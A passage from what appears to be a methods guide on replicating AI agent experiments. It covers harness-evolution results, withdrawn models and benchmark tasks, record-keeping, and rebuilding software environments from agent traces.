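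In two runs of the directory-copying task, one needed a single revision of the evaluator and the other needed two, but both produced correct folders with the same digest. The runs would not have counted as matching under a criterion that required identical evaluators, so the plan should state whether to compare the process or the final result.

Replication gives people more freedom, and they have to say which part of a claim they are testing. In *EvolveNet*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had several copies of an agent's harness evolve on different tasks, then combined the changes into one shared harness. They tested this on 150 database questions and repeated it with another model:

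| Harness | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Best single evolved copy | 69.3% | 72.0% |
| Combined | 70.7% | 72.7% |

The claim that evolution improves the harness held up well, with gains of 13.4 and 10.0 points. The claim that combining beats choosing the best copy has little support here, since the differences were only two questions with one model and one question with the other. Nie and colleagues found larger differences on other benchmarks, including 68.5% against 59.5% on 200 data-science problems. They had fixed the method for combining changes before those tests, so the results are a better check than those from the database questions used during development.

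All these tests come from one team and share its code. Ideally, an independent team would write its own harness from the description and use the original code only to investigate a disagreement. If its result differed, the manifests would help it list the possible causes, but it would still have to vary them one at a time to find the actual one.

### When a model, fixture or dependency is gone

After a provider withdraws a model, the stored outputs still allow a replay, but an exact rerun becomes impossible. Syed and Silaghi recommend treating a hosted model's identifier as a dependency that will expire. In their tests, two trials failed because Gemini 2.5 Pro was unavailable, although the provider had just accepted requests to count tokens for it. Their rules forbade substituting another model, so they recorded the failures. A team planning a rerun should first check that the model can generate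 an answer, and finish before any announced retirement date.

Testing the edit on a successor model is a replication and requires a new plan and fresh trials of both parent and candidate. If both versions pass 112 of 150 trials on the new model, the original claim may still have been true. The new model may run a project's tests without being told to, in which case the edit is no longer needed.

Poor records can make a rerun impossible even if the model is still available. Li, Yuksel and colleagues requested a Claude model by the general name "sonnet", which their later session records identify as Claude Sonnet 5. They had no log of which model they used in the interactive sessions that built the first evaluators, so they identify it only as Claude.

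If a benchmark's owner withdraws 2 of the 50 tasks, the second team should recalculate the first team's result on the remaining 48 and run only those tasks. Both results will then cover the same tasks, with 144 trials per version. The manifest should keep the fixture's digest and the old scores even if the team has to delete the files.

Replacing tasks changes the test. Nie and colleagues ran the reference solutions for 400 data-science problems before using them, and 39 failed the problems' own hidden tests, mostly because of differences in the software environment. They replaced each affected problem with a working one for the same library where they could. When they ran out of problems for TensorFlow and PyTorch, they took some from the four largest libraries. This kept the total at 400 but changed the mix of libraries, so a rerun needs their final list of problems.

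If a package is no longer available and nobody saved the container image, a team repeating the experiment has to rebuild the environment. *Trace2Eval* (2026) describes a way to do this from an agent's trace. A recovery agent builds a likely starting environment, runs the recorded tool calls in order and compares each result with the original. A model scores the match from 0 to 1, and the agent improves the environment over several rounds of replay before saving it as an image.

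This method can check only the parts of the environment that the trace used. A high average score could also hide one wrong test result that changes a verdict. The invented team stored the patches from all 1,050 trials, so it can do a stricter check by running the evaluator on them in the rebuilt environment and looking for changed verdicts. Even if no verdicts change, the rebuilt image needs its own digest and a new plan record, because a new patch may use a part of the environment that no old patch used.
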